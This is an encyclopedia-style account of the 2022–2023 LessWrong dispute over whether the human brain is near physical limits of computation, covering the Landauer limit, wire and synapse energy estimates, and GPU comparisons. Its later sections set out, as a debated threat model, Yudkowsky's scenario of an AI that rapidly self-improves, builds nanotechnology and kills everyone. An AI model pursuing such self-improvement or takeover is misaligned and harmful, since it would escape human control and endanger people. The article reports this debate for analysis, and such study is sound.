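# The LessWrong dispute over the brain's physical efficiency and AI doom, 2022–2023

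## Background: the posts, the people and the energy cost of erasing a bit

The LessWrong dispute over brain efficiency was about how close the human brain comes to the physical limits of computation, and what that implies about the danger from artificial intelligence. It ran mainly from January 2022 to July 2023 on LessWrong, a forum for long essays on rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Jacob Cannell, a forum member who runs a computing company, held that the brain is close to the best that any ordinary computer could do on the same power. Yudkowsky had written that the brain falls short of the limit by a factor of about half a million. Several forum members then disputed Cannell's physics, and others said that it had little bearing on whether AI would kill everyone, whether or not it was correct.

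Cannell set out the stakes in his January 2022 post *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain is six orders of magnitude (a million times) less efficient than the practical limits allow, a job on which it spends ten watts could in principle run on ten microwatts. A machine that had only just matched the brain could then still improve its hardware a millionfold. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at the existing rate of progress, though an AI that sped up research might do it in far less time. If the brain is already near the limits, a machine that matches it has little room left for such improvement.

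### The participants

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, and has argued since the 2000s that a superhuman AI would by default destroy humanity. Cannell began *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) by comparing credentials. He wrote that Yudkowsky had the literary talent, while he himself had worked almost entirely on neuroscience, deep learning and programming GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI runs. He also has a commercial interest in GPUs. A company release, *VAST.AI Becomes First GPU Rental Marketplace To Offer AMD Support* (2024), lists him as chief executive of Vast.ai, a market for rented GPUs that he says he started in 2018. Most of the objections concerned physics, which he did not list among his specialities.

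Four critics made most of the technical arguments against Cannell. DaemonicSigil and spxtr wrote under pseudonyms. Steven Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety. Ege Erdil rejected Cannell's thermodynamics without accepting Yudkowsky's forecast. He later attacked the doom argument from another direction in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics of their company who say its work will destroy the world.

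### What Yudkowsky means by foom

"Foom" is forum slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it far surpasses human ability before anyone can react. "Hard takeoff" means the same thing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky credits I. J. Good with the thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter machine, which could build a smarter one still, until the last of them vastly exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky debated the idea at length with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, and his institute republished the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

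In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky reasons from compound interest. If you put the same sum into bonds every year and spend the proceeds, your returns grow linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If you reinvest the proceeds, your returns grow in proportion to what you already have, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). Human engineers improving a computer are like the first investor because their brains stay the same, while an AI that rewrites its own thinking is like the second. Yudkowsky expected the AI's improvements either to peter out, because each contributed too little to the next, or to accelerate rapidly. He thought steady growth at a pace humans could follow was unlikely, because it would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

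One commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation sets no threshold between slow and fast growth and can't be used to predict speed without an estimate of m. Yudkowsky made a claim about speed without such an estimate, though he granted that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff numerically. When another commenter asked how he could then call a moderate pace unlikely, he replied that the speeds humans could follow are a small part of a very wide range, so an AI would either stall or improve too fast for humans to follow. That reply assumes that the possible growth rates are spread that widely, which an estimate of m would have to show. Yudkowsky also called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor here", although the argument later turned to the physics of hardware.

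The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines foom as a jump in ability that takes minutes, days or months. In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours rather than years or decades, but in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he added that his core argument did not need a one-week jump and would still hold if the jump took two years. Cannell argued against the quick version. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* (2023) he defined foom as a rise from the ability of a single human to that of a whole civilisation "in a matter of only days or hours", after which the AI dismantles humanity. The word mostly had that meaning in 2023. An obstacle to an overnight jump might not rule out Yudkowsky's two-year version.

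### The order of events

The dispute began with an aside in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue that Yudkowsky published in late 2021 to argue against using estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He asserted that a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a human's using less computation than the brain does, partly because biology is wasteful. Nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre to prepare for the next signal, and he estimated that the brain is roughly half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. That is 5.7 orders of magnitude, which Cannell rounds to six.

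Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* followed in January 2022. It surveys the brain's energy use, size, speed and circuitry, and concludes that the brain's energy use is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a device of its size. It drew little discussion for more than a year.

On 24 April 2023, Cannell published *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, which used his earlier analysis against Yudkowsky. He called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" on thermodynamics and argued that the prediction of doom rested on mistaken assumptions about the brain. DaemonicSigil replied the same day with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which disputed only the claim about energy and did not address the forecast.

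Two days later, on 26 April, a forum member who admired Cannell's analysis but admitted that he could not judge it announced the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). He would reward entries that engaged with the technical claims and advanced the argument, but he would not rule on who was right. General remarks about doom would not count. Another member offered to match the money. On 27 April Cannell published his second essay on foom, partly a rewrite of the first and partly an answer to DaemonicSigil.

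The argument then moved into comment threads, where the organiser counted more than a hundred substantial comments. Much of it narrowed to the energy that a signal loses in a wire, and Byrnes gave his position on that question on 21 June in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. On 24 July the organiser awarded $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes in the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), and said there that he had become much more sceptical of Cannell's view.

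### The least heat from erasing a bit

Everyone in the dispute accepted the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit, but they disagreed about what it implies. The physicist Rolf Landauer published the limit in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*.

Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, say 0, whatever its value was before. A memory cell can be thought of as a box that holds a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle. The bit is 0 when the molecule is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. Erasure must leave the molecule in the left half, whichever half it started in.

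Physicists measure this kind of uncertainty as entropy. For a system that could equally well be in any of W states, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm. Erasure takes W from 2 to 1. The entropy of the cell therefore falls from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. But the second law of thermodynamics forbids the total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Hence Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and

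Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The box also shows where the heat comes from. If we remove the partition, the molecule can wander through the whole volume V. We then push a piston in slowly from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule exerts a pressure of kT divided by the remaining volume, so the work needed to go from V to V/2 is kT ln 2, and pushing faster takes more. The molecule stays at the temperature of the walls, so its average energy doesn't change and all the work passes into the walls as heat.

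At 300 kelvin, a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying by ln 2, about 0.693, gives a limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, or 0.018 electronvolts. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. At body temperature the limit is about 3 per cent higher, and ten watts, the figure Cannell uses for the brain, would be enough for roughly 3 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

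Copying a bit can require as much energy as erasing one. In Byrnes's example, a circuit overwrites one bit with a copy of another. The pair could be 00, 01, 10 or 11 before the operation but only 00 or 11 after it, so its entropy falls by k ln 2 and the circuit must release the same heat as in an erasure. Arithmetic loses information in a similar way, and DaemonicSigil used an addition to illustrate the scale. Adding two 8-bit numbers, keeping an 8-bit sum and discarding the originals reduces sixteen bits to eight, so the minimum energy is that of eight erasures, or about 0.14 electronvolts.

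Laboratory devices have come near the limit of kT ln 2. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy's notes on its talks with the physicist, Riedel describes them as very special-purpose devices built to get close to the limit. He also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near it. He gave that opinion before the dispute began, so he wasn't taking a side in it, but he was discussing only the kT ln 2 limit. Cannell argued that the minimum energy is many times higher for a bit that a computer must switch reliably and at a useful speed.

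### Irreversible and reversible computers

Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The operation is irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10.

A controlled-NOT gate, by contrast, takes two bits, leaves the first unchanged, and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying the gate again restores the second bit, so no information is lost and Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the energy used. A computer that used only reversible steps like this could in principle spend less than kT ln 2 per operation.

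A reversible computer would also have to recover the energy in its signals, much as an electric car returns some of its braking energy to the battery. Brains and today's chips are both conventional, irreversible computers and do not do this. In a chip, a wire that carries a 1 holds electric charge, and when the signal changes to 0, the circuit drains the charge and its energy turns to heat. In a nerve cell, ions rush through the membrane with each spike, and the cell burns fuel to pump them back.

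The phrase "thermodynamic limit" can therefore refer to the limit physics sets on any computer or to the one it sets on conventional computers, and much of the argument in April 2023 came from switching between the two meanings. Cannell said that he meant conventional computers. When a commenter complained that he often left the qualifier out, he agreed that he should be more careful. He doubted that reversible computing would ever be practical at room temperature, and described the field as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. He had some support from outside the forum in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), in which Wolpert reports that contemporary statistical physicists pay the subject little attention because they regard it as a non-starter. DaemonicSigil answered that this is a judgement about engineering,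 which future inventors or AIs might overturn, whereas the second law will continue to hold.

### The Pareto frontier

Cannell's broader claim was that the brain is near the Pareto frontier for a practical ten-watt computer. The frontier is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. A fast chip that uses a lot of power and a slow chip that uses little may both be on the frontier. A third chip that is as slow as the second and uses as much power as the first is not, because the first is faster for the same power and the second uses less power at the same speed. Cannell's example was Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. Early chips were so far from the frontier that engineers could make them faster, smaller and more energy-efficient all at once, but those easy gains run out as a technology matures.

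A design on the frontier can still be beaten on other measures. The forum member Vaniver pointed out that a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet flies faster and carries more passengers. Similarly, none of Cannell's claims about ten watts rule out a computer that draws a thousand times the brain's power and thinks a thousand times faster.

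## Cannell's case that the brain is close to the physical limits

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated the minimum power a conventional computer would need to do the brain's work, and compared it with the ten watts he attributed to the brain. He counted the work of carrying signals between cells along nerve fibres and the work of combining those signals at synapses, the junctions between cells. He put the minimum for each at between 0.1 and 1 watt. He then checked the answer against graphics chips, and added less exact arguments about how well the brain organises its circuits and how quickly it learns.

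### The energy of a reliable bit

Both estimates start from a higher price per bit than the Landauer limit of 0.018 electronvolts. Cannell points out that the limit applies only if a computer can take forever over each operation or can tolerate getting half of them wrong. A bit that has to keep its value must sit behind an energy barrier, because the random jostling of heat keeps pushing on it. For a barrier of height E, the chance that heat carries the bit over it is about

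α = e^(−E/kT).

At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a bit flips nearly half the time with a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts and about once in fifty tries with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts. Cannell's own figures, 49 per cent and 1 per cent, are close to these. For 1 electronvolt he gives an error rate of 10⁻²⁵, where the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, more than a hundred million times higher. This hardly affects his energy estimates, because the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and about 1.5 electronvolts would be enough to reach 10⁻²⁵.

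Cannell puts the energy of an unreliable bit at 0.1 electronvolts, about 5 times the Landauer limit, and that of a reliable bit at 1 electronvolt, about 55 times the limit. DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a computer must use this energy to hold the bit but need not lose it all as heat. Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose it all.

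### Carrying signals

Cannell applies the same bit energy to wires. Following the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, he treats any device as made of tiles, the smallest elements that can hold a bit. A wire is a row of tiles, and each tile uses one bit energy to copy the bit from its neighbour. He sets the length of a tile to the de Broglie wavelength of an electron, roughly the distance over which quantum mechanics makes its position uncertain. That is about 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) for an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy, and about 3 nanometres at 0.1 electronvolts. He notes that atoms in silicon and small molecules are about this size.

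An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a reliable signal takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for each nanometre it travels. A millimetre is a million nanometres, so the signal takes 10⁻¹³ joules, or 100 femtojoules, per bit per millimetre. At a tenth of a volt, the same calculation gives about 10 femtojoules, although a signal that weak needs extra circuitry to correct its errors.

Real wires on chips fall in this range, and Cannell called the match excellent. One of the circuits he cites, which Sunghyun Park and colleagues described in 2013, used 40.4 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. He also wrote that the tile model had repeatedly given him the right order of magnitude before he looked up the measured value. The predicted range spans a factor of ten, so a wire's energy use can fall within it even if the model doesn't describe that wire. Byrnes wrote in *My side of an argument with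 Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that the thermodynamic limit on the energy needed to move a bit is zero, far below what chips lose.

Cannell accepted that some signals can travel using almost no energy per unit of distance. Light can, but its wavelength is about a thousand times larger than an electron's, which makes optical parts too bulky for the short connections that fill most of a chip. He cited a commercial optical link that uses 5 picojoules (5,000 femtojoules) per bit at any distance, so it uses less energy than a wire at 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre only beyond 5 centimetres. Superconducting wires would also avoid the energy loss, but he thought them even less practical for the foreseeable future. His limit therefore applies to ordinary wires and nerve fibres.

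The brain has roughly a billion metres of nerve fibre, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. Cannell takes an average traffic of 10 bits a second, though some nerve cells manage up to 90. The power needed is then

10 bits per second × 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre = 1 watt,

or about 0.1 watts if the signals are less reliable or the traffic is lighter.

Cannell says that estimates of the energy the brain's fibres actually use are in this range or within an order of magnitude of it. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, for example, estimated the energy of a spike, the electrical pulse by which nerve cells signal, as it jumps between gaps in a fibre's insulation. The gaps are about a millimetre apart and each jump takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which is 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometre and less than twice the Landauer limit. The tile model gives the same figure for an unreliable signal, at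 0.1 electronvolts every 3 nanometres, but Cannell's figure for a reliable signal is 20 times as high. If Merkle's estimate is right and the tile model holds, the brain must be using low-energy, unreliable signals, and the lower figure of 0.1 watts is the better estimate of the minimum.

Cannell takes the brain's layout as given here. The calculation gives the minimum energy needed to send that much traffic along that much fibre. He leaves open whether a better design could do the same thinking with less fibre, which he treats as a question about circuits.

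### Combining signals at a synapse

The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and a spike reaches each of them about once every two seconds on average, which makes 10¹⁴ events a second. Cannell treats each event as a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in an artificial neural network. The synapse multiplies the incoming signal by its strength, and the receiving cell adds the result to what its other synapses deliver. Some synapses do more than this, so he allows up to ten such steps per event, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second.

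Cannell argues that a synapse can perform multiplication even though each spike is all or nothing, because the timing of spikes also carries a value. At some synapses, two spikes in quick succession produce three times the response of one, and three spikes produce nine times.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith had already estimated how many arithmetic operations per second it would take to match the brain. Cannell found the central estimate reasonable but the range much too wide. He complained that Carlsmith had ignored the energy used by wiring and misjudged the limits of analogue computation.

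Analogue computation means calculating with physical quantities. A synapse releases a chemical transmitter that lets ions (charged atoms) through the membrane of the receiving cell, and the size of the flow represents the result. Heat noise affects each ion, so the precision of the result depends on how many ions take part.

To see how, suppose that the signal consists of N charge carriers and that each ends up in the wrong state with probability α. A count of N carriers can distinguish about N different values, which is log₂ N bits. But the number of misplaced carriers varies randomly from one occasion to the next with a variance of Nα(1 − α), and this noise wipes out ½ log₂(2πe·Nα(1 − α)) bits. The precision that remains is

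b = log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe·Nα(1 − α)).

The brain works at about 70 millivolts, where α is about 0.06. The factor 2πe·α(1 − α) is then 0.96, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. The formula simplifies to b = ½ log₂ N, or N = 4ᵇ, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many carriers. Cannell notes that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar derived the same relation in 1998 by a different method.

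Cannell assumes 8 bits, which takes 4⁸ or 65,536 carriers. He rounds this to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, the exact number gives about 6,600 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, for each multiplication. The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second would then take 0.1 to 1 watt. The power needed drops steeply at lower precision:

| Precision | Charge carriers | Energy per operation | Power for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second |
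|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 26 eV | 0.0004 to 0.004 W |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 100 eV | 0.002 to 0.02 W |
| 6 bits | 4,096 | 410 eV | 0.007 to 0.07 W |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 6,600 eV | 0.1 to 1 W |

The choice of 8 bits therefore matters more than any other number in the estimate, and Cannell conceded that it might look arbitrary. He defended it partly by citing research on artificial networks, which need around 5 to 8 bits per connection while they learn but can run on fewer afterwards. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* he explained that learning needs more bits because a connection has to add up many small, noisy corrections over time, and these would be lost to rounding if it stored its strength too coarsely. He also observed that 8 bits is about the point at which digital multipliers start to use less energy than analogue ones.

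His most direct evidence is less favourable to his case. Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and found a mean precision of around 5 bits. If every synapse worked at 5 bits, the minimum energy would be 1/64 of Cannell's figure. He replied that synapses vary widely and that the precise ones use so much more energy that they account for most of the average. He is right, but how much they raise the average depends on how many there are. If one synapse in ten worked at 8 bits and the rest at 5, the average energy use would be about a ninth of his figure, and the total would be 0.01 to 0.1 watts.

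Using the formula, Cannell predicts that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission, about ten times the number of transmitter molecules that the sending cell releases. He reports that his prediction matches an estimate by the neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin. The match is some evidence that synapses work at roughly 8-bit precision. It can't show that a better device would need as many carriers, and Yudkowsky attacked Cannell's estimate on this point.

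Cannell's comparison with human engineering has a similar limitation. He found that the most efficient analogue chips then in development used about as much energy per operation as his figure for the brain, and only at precisions below 4 bits. Engineers had evidently not beaten the synapse, but his own formula allows a 4-bit operation to use 250 times less energy than that, so the chips were also far from the physical limit.

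In the 2023 thread he added an estimate based on digital circuits. A synapse also stores its own strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, and he reckoned that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do all of that. Each transistor would use 1 electronvolt per operation, and the wiring would use about ten times as much. One synaptic operation would then use 10⁵ to 10⁶ electronvolts, and 10¹⁴ of them a second would use between 1.6 and 16 watts. The top of that range is more than the brain uses. Either some of the inputs are too high or the brain uses less energy than the best digital circuit could, and Cannell did think that analogue devices are more energy-efficient at low precision.

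### Whether a synapse really multiplies

One commenter in the prize thread accepted that a precise 8-bit analogue multiplication might require that much but still rejected the conclusion. He argued that if a computer needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to simulate a box of gas, it doesn't follow that the gas particles are performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Similarly, a multiplication may be a good model of a synapse over some range of inputs, but one can't give the brain two arbitrary numbers and get their product, as one can with a chip. He also thought that one could remove many neurons without greatly changing what the brain computes, much as engineers prune artificial networks.

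Cannell replied that the same complaint applies to any student's first GPU experiment, which wastes most of the chip's capacity and might spend much of its time multiplying by numbers close to zero. People still rate the chip by the operations it could perform and blame the waste on the software. He rated the brain's hardware the same way.

That is a fair way to compare two pieces of hardware, but Cannell's minimum is the energy for doing what the synapses do, and a mind that needed fewer or cruder operations would have a lower minimum. Carlsmith also warns in his report that the most efficient way of performing a task need not resemble the brain's way. One of his methods divides the brain's energy use by a physical minimum per operation to find the most operations the brain could be doing. Cannell's 10⁻¹⁵ joules works well for that purpose, and implies that ten watts could power at most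 10¹⁶ such operations a second, but it works less well for finding how little energy thinking could take.

### Adding up the budget

By Cannell's estimates, fibres and synapses together need between 0.2 and 2 watts. The brain uses ten watts, which is 50 times the lower figure and 5 times the upper one. He concluded that the brain is "probably at or within an OOM [order of magnitude] or so" of the limits for its size. The upper figure supports this, but the lower one puts the brain nearly two orders of magnitude from the limits, and further still if most synapses work at 5 bits. Neither figure includes the energy cells use to stay alive, which a machine might not need.

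The similarity of the two results also led Cannell to lean towards the higher count of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If wiring has to use around a watt anyway, he reasoned, synapses can use up to about a watt without adding much to the brain's total power use. That inference works only if evolution had already balanced the power used by wiring and synapses, which is part of what he was trying to establish.

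Cannell also qualified his claim with the words "given its size". He thought a smaller brain with shorter fibres could use less energy, and he put the brain within "a few OOM" (orders of magnitude) of the limit for a computer of any size. He saw heat as the obstacle to shrinking it.

### Checking against graphics chips

GPUs allow a separate check, because their transistor counts and power draw are known. Cannell took a typical 2021 model with about 10¹⁰ transistors, half of which switch in each of its 10⁹ cycles a second. If every switch used 1 electronvolt, the chip would run on about one watt. It drew about a hundred, two orders of magnitude above the limit. But transistors also need wires to carry their output, and Cannell supposed that each needs perhaps ten tiles of wire at the very least, which narrows the gap to about one order of magnitude.

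Cannell cited in support a forecast by Cavin and colleagues of the smallest transistors that conventional silicon will allow. A GPU built from them would hold three trillion transistors, about 100 times as many as the 2021 chip, but would be only about three times as energy-efficient. Running all its transistors at the usual speed would take ten kilowatts.

The 2021 GPU could also perform low-precision multiplications at about the rate Cannell estimated for the brain. For this comparison he put the GPU's power at about 300 watts, thirty times the brain's. If the GPU uses one or two orders of magnitude more power than the physical minimum, that minimum is between 3 and 30 watts. The brain, at ten watts, is in the middle of that range, so he concluded that it must be within an order of magnitude or two of the limit.

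The weakness in Cannell's argument is that he defined the limit as the minimum for a device that does all the same logic as the GPU, at the same speed and error rate. A GPU uses a great many switches to multiply two small numbers, and a device that needed fewer would have a lower limit. Yudkowsky made this objection in the prize thread and cited a report of analogue hardware that multiplies using a hundredth of the energy. Cannell agreed that this sounded about right. A hundredth of 300 watts is 3 watts, which is within an order of magnitude of the brain's power use but below it.

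Yudkowsky had understood Cannell to be claiming that GPUs were nearly as efficient as the brain and so nearly as efficient as anything could be. Cannell denied it, and Yudkowsky accepted that he had misread him. The arithmetic takes only a small part of the energy that a GPU would need to imitate a brain, because the chip keeps its data in separate memory and has to fetch it. A network the size of the brain has about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths. The memory is about 3 centimetres from the processor, or 3 × 10⁷ nanometres, so reading every connection once takes

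10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre × 3 × 10⁷ nanometres = 3,000 joules.

Doing that a hundred times a second, about as fast as the brain works, would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids nearly all of this power use because each synapse stores its own strength and does its own multiplying. Only the signals between cells have to travel long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those than connections.

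Engineers get round the problem by having the chip use each number many times each time it fetches one. Erdil explained that multiplying two N-by-N tables of numbers takes about 2N³ arithmetic steps but only about 3N² transfers to and from memory, so with large tables the chip does a lot of arithmetic per transfer. A brain-like network that handles one input at a time gets only about one arithmetic step per transfer. Cannell put the GPU's capacity at about a thousand steps per transfer, so it works efficiently only when it processes roughly a thousand inputs together.

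Cannell concluded that a brain-sized network would need about a thousand GPUs to hold it in memory, and that those GPUs could then run about a thousand copies at once, each using a kilowatt or less. This is good evidence that the brain's layout is better than a GPU's for this kind of work. It is weak evidence about how close the brain is to the best possible machine, because chips that combine memory and arithmetic would also avoid most of the data transfers between them. Cannell expected hardware to develop in that direction.

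### Circuits and learning

A brain could use energy efficiently on each operation and still waste it by performing too many. Cannell addressed this with arguments he called harder to quantify. In *Brain Efficiency* he wrote that it is difficult to make strong statements about the efficiency of circuits, but that the evidence he knew of was most compatible with high efficiency.

Cannell started with speed. People can recognise an object in a picture in 100 milliseconds to a second. Nerve cells need about 10 milliseconds to collect a few spikes and pass the result on, so recognition takes a dozen to a hundred steps. Cannell inferred that the visual system uses close to the smallest possible number of steps. He argued that the same holds for other abilities, because the cortex is a general learning system that would learn to process sound or sonar if its inputs were wired differently.

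A commenter objected that some other method might use far fewer operations in total but need a thousand steps one after another. At 10 milliseconds a step, that would take the brain ten seconds per picture, so evolution could never have used it. A brain built from slow parts has to work in few steps, whether or not that keeps total work low. Cannell answered that methods with many steps and little memory lose much of their advantage once one counts the energy for fetching data, since a wide, parallel design can keep its memory beside its processors.

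He also pointed to similarities between brains and engineered systems. The retina compresses images with a small network that looks close to optimal for its energy and space. Artificial networks that learn from natural images develop the same kinds of features in their early layers as the first visual area of the cortex, so reliably that their absence often means a bug. The best-known design for multiplying a list of numbers by a table of connection strengths is a grid of crossing wires with an analogue device at each crossing, and he saw a three-dimensional version of it in the cerebellum. He thought evolution and engineering had arrived at similar solutions independently, and he took this as strong evidence that the solutions are good.

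Byrnes found that evidence weak because, even if brains and artificial networks are about equally efficient at a task, an undiscovered third method might still be much better than either. Cannell replied that biology had proved near-optimal on so many other measures that one should expect the same here. Some of those measures were also in dispute, which limits how persuasive his reply is to anyone who doubted them.

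Cannell narrows the claim further in the post's footnotes. He limits it to tasks the brain evolved to do, such as seeing, and says the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. He also excludes the methods people learn and invent, including those they use to discover physics or design AI systems.

Cannell also compared how much data people and the AI systems of 2021 learn from. By his count, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 100 billion words, while someone who hears or reads five words a second for 64 years gets through about 10 billion. From the trend in such models, he estimated that they would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more words than people do to match human abilities. He attributed part of the gap to the training data, because a person also sees and handles the things that words describe.

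The comparison was closer for vision and games. The best image classifiers had overtaken trained people on ImageNet, a standard set of about a million labelled photographs, and some could match a human expert with about 100 labelled examples per category. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, reached champion level at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly what a human professional might play in ten years. But it examined many more imagined positions per move than a person could. Cannell calculated that a machine with a clock a million times faster than the brain's would have matched ten years of human practice in about five minutes if it had learned as much as a person does from each step of thought, whereas AlphaZero took about 30 hours.

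He concluded that none of this showed the brain to be an inefficient learner for its size and power, and that AI researchers could probably still learn from it. The comparisons support that, but they only compare the brain with the AI systems that existed then, while the energy argument at least tried to measure it against physical limits.

### The claim and its qualifiers

Cannell concludes the post by claiming that no conventional learning machine could be much more efficient than the brain if it were limited to the same ten watts, a radius of about 10 centimetres (which the brain needs for cooling) and about 10 billion moments of experience to learn from. He excludes reversible and quantum computers in a footnote, because he expected human-level AI to arrive on ordinary hardware long before anyone could build a brain-sized reversible or quantum computer.

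Cannell did not think these limits put human-level AI out of reach. He wrote that if researchers already knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train about a thousand brain-sized agents on a thousand GPUs in about a month, for roughly a million dollars. He expected better software and more brain-like chips to eventually cut the power each agent needs from about a kilowatt to about ten watts.

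In April 2023, when the prize contest opened, Cannell condensed his position into six points, which the organiser added to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*:

1. Computers consist of smaller computers, down to elements a few nanometres across. Shrinking them further would take very exotic technology, if it is possible at all.
2. At that scale heat noise is comparable to the Landauer limit, and a computer that is both fast and reliable needs many times that energy per bit.
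3. A wire is a row of elements that copy a bit from one place to the next. Wires that avoid the energy loss exist, but they are too large or too slow, so neither brains nor chips use them for this purpose.
4. Fully reversible computers are possible in theory, but they pay heavily in size and speed. They cannot erase intermediate results, they let errors build up, and they are very sensitive to disturbance.
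5. The brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical ten-watt computers, and makes reasonably good compromises between size, speed, heat and energy as a platform for intelligence.
6. Computers are approaching the same frontier from a different region of it, and the shrinking of their parts is nearly over.

The list originally had only the first four points. A commenter complained that Cannell's "central" claims didn't mention the brain, and that he kept moving between stronger and weaker versions of his case. Cannell agreed the criticism was fair, relabelled the four as background and added the last two. The commenter had been inclined to accept the original four, but thought them far too weak to support what Cannell said about foom.

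The fifth point is a weaker claim than the 2022 conclusion about energy. When Yudkowsky questioned him in the same thread, Cannell said he wasn't certain that synapses work almost as efficiently as physics allows, but believed they were "reasonably efficient in a pareto tradeoff sense". That claim could be true even if his minimum of 0.2 to 2 watts were too high. To refute it, a critic would have to describe a practical ten-watt computer that outperforms the brain outright, and which computers are practical can't be determined from physics alone.

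## Cannell's case against a sudden AI takeover

In April 2023 Cannell used his physical argument about the brain to dispute Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden AI takeover. He argued that if the brain is already close to the best practical design for the power it uses, an AI that has just matched a person can't become a million times more capable within days. That conclusion doesn't follow from physics alone, so he also relied on claims about where intelligence comes from, how many GPUs exist and what an AI learns from human writing. He made most of these claims in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and developed the rest three days later in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*.

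### The doom model he attributed to Yudkowsky

Cannell thought that Yudkowsky's forecast rested on four beliefs:

1. The brain is inefficient hardware, wasteful of energy and of most other things that matter for intelligence.
2. The mind is inefficient software, a tangle of special-purpose tricks that evolution patched together.
3. There is enormous room for better technology, above all through strong nanotechnology: machines that build things molecule by molecule and far outperform living cells, as the engineer K. Eric Drexler envisaged.
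4. Human minds fill a tiny corner of a vast space of possible minds, so an AI will almost certainly be alien.

In the sudden takeover scenario, some team finds the key to intelligence and builds an AI at about the human level. The AI rewrites its own program and becomes many times more efficient. When the gains from software run out, it develops nanotechnology, grows further, and kills everyone within days or hours. Cannell accepted only that someone would build an AI a bit smarter than people. He argued that there is little or no room for the self-improvement that follows if the brain and mind are already efficient, and that doom is not the default outcome if AIs are not alien, however fast they improve.

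Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on these beliefs, since huge data centres or faster clock speeds could also produce AIs much smarter than people. Cannell seems to have conceded a little on the wording. The list Habryka quoted from *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* has an item headed "The brain inefficiency assumption", and the later text drops "assumption" from the headings.

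Cannell had better support for attributing the nanotechnology to Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to quickly deliver advances that would take humans decades, probably including "full-scale molecular nanotechnology". In that passage, though, the AI achieves nanotechnology once it is far smarter than anything else, whereas Cannell treated nanotechnology mainly as a way for the AI to get smarter.

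### From an efficient brain to a slow takeoff

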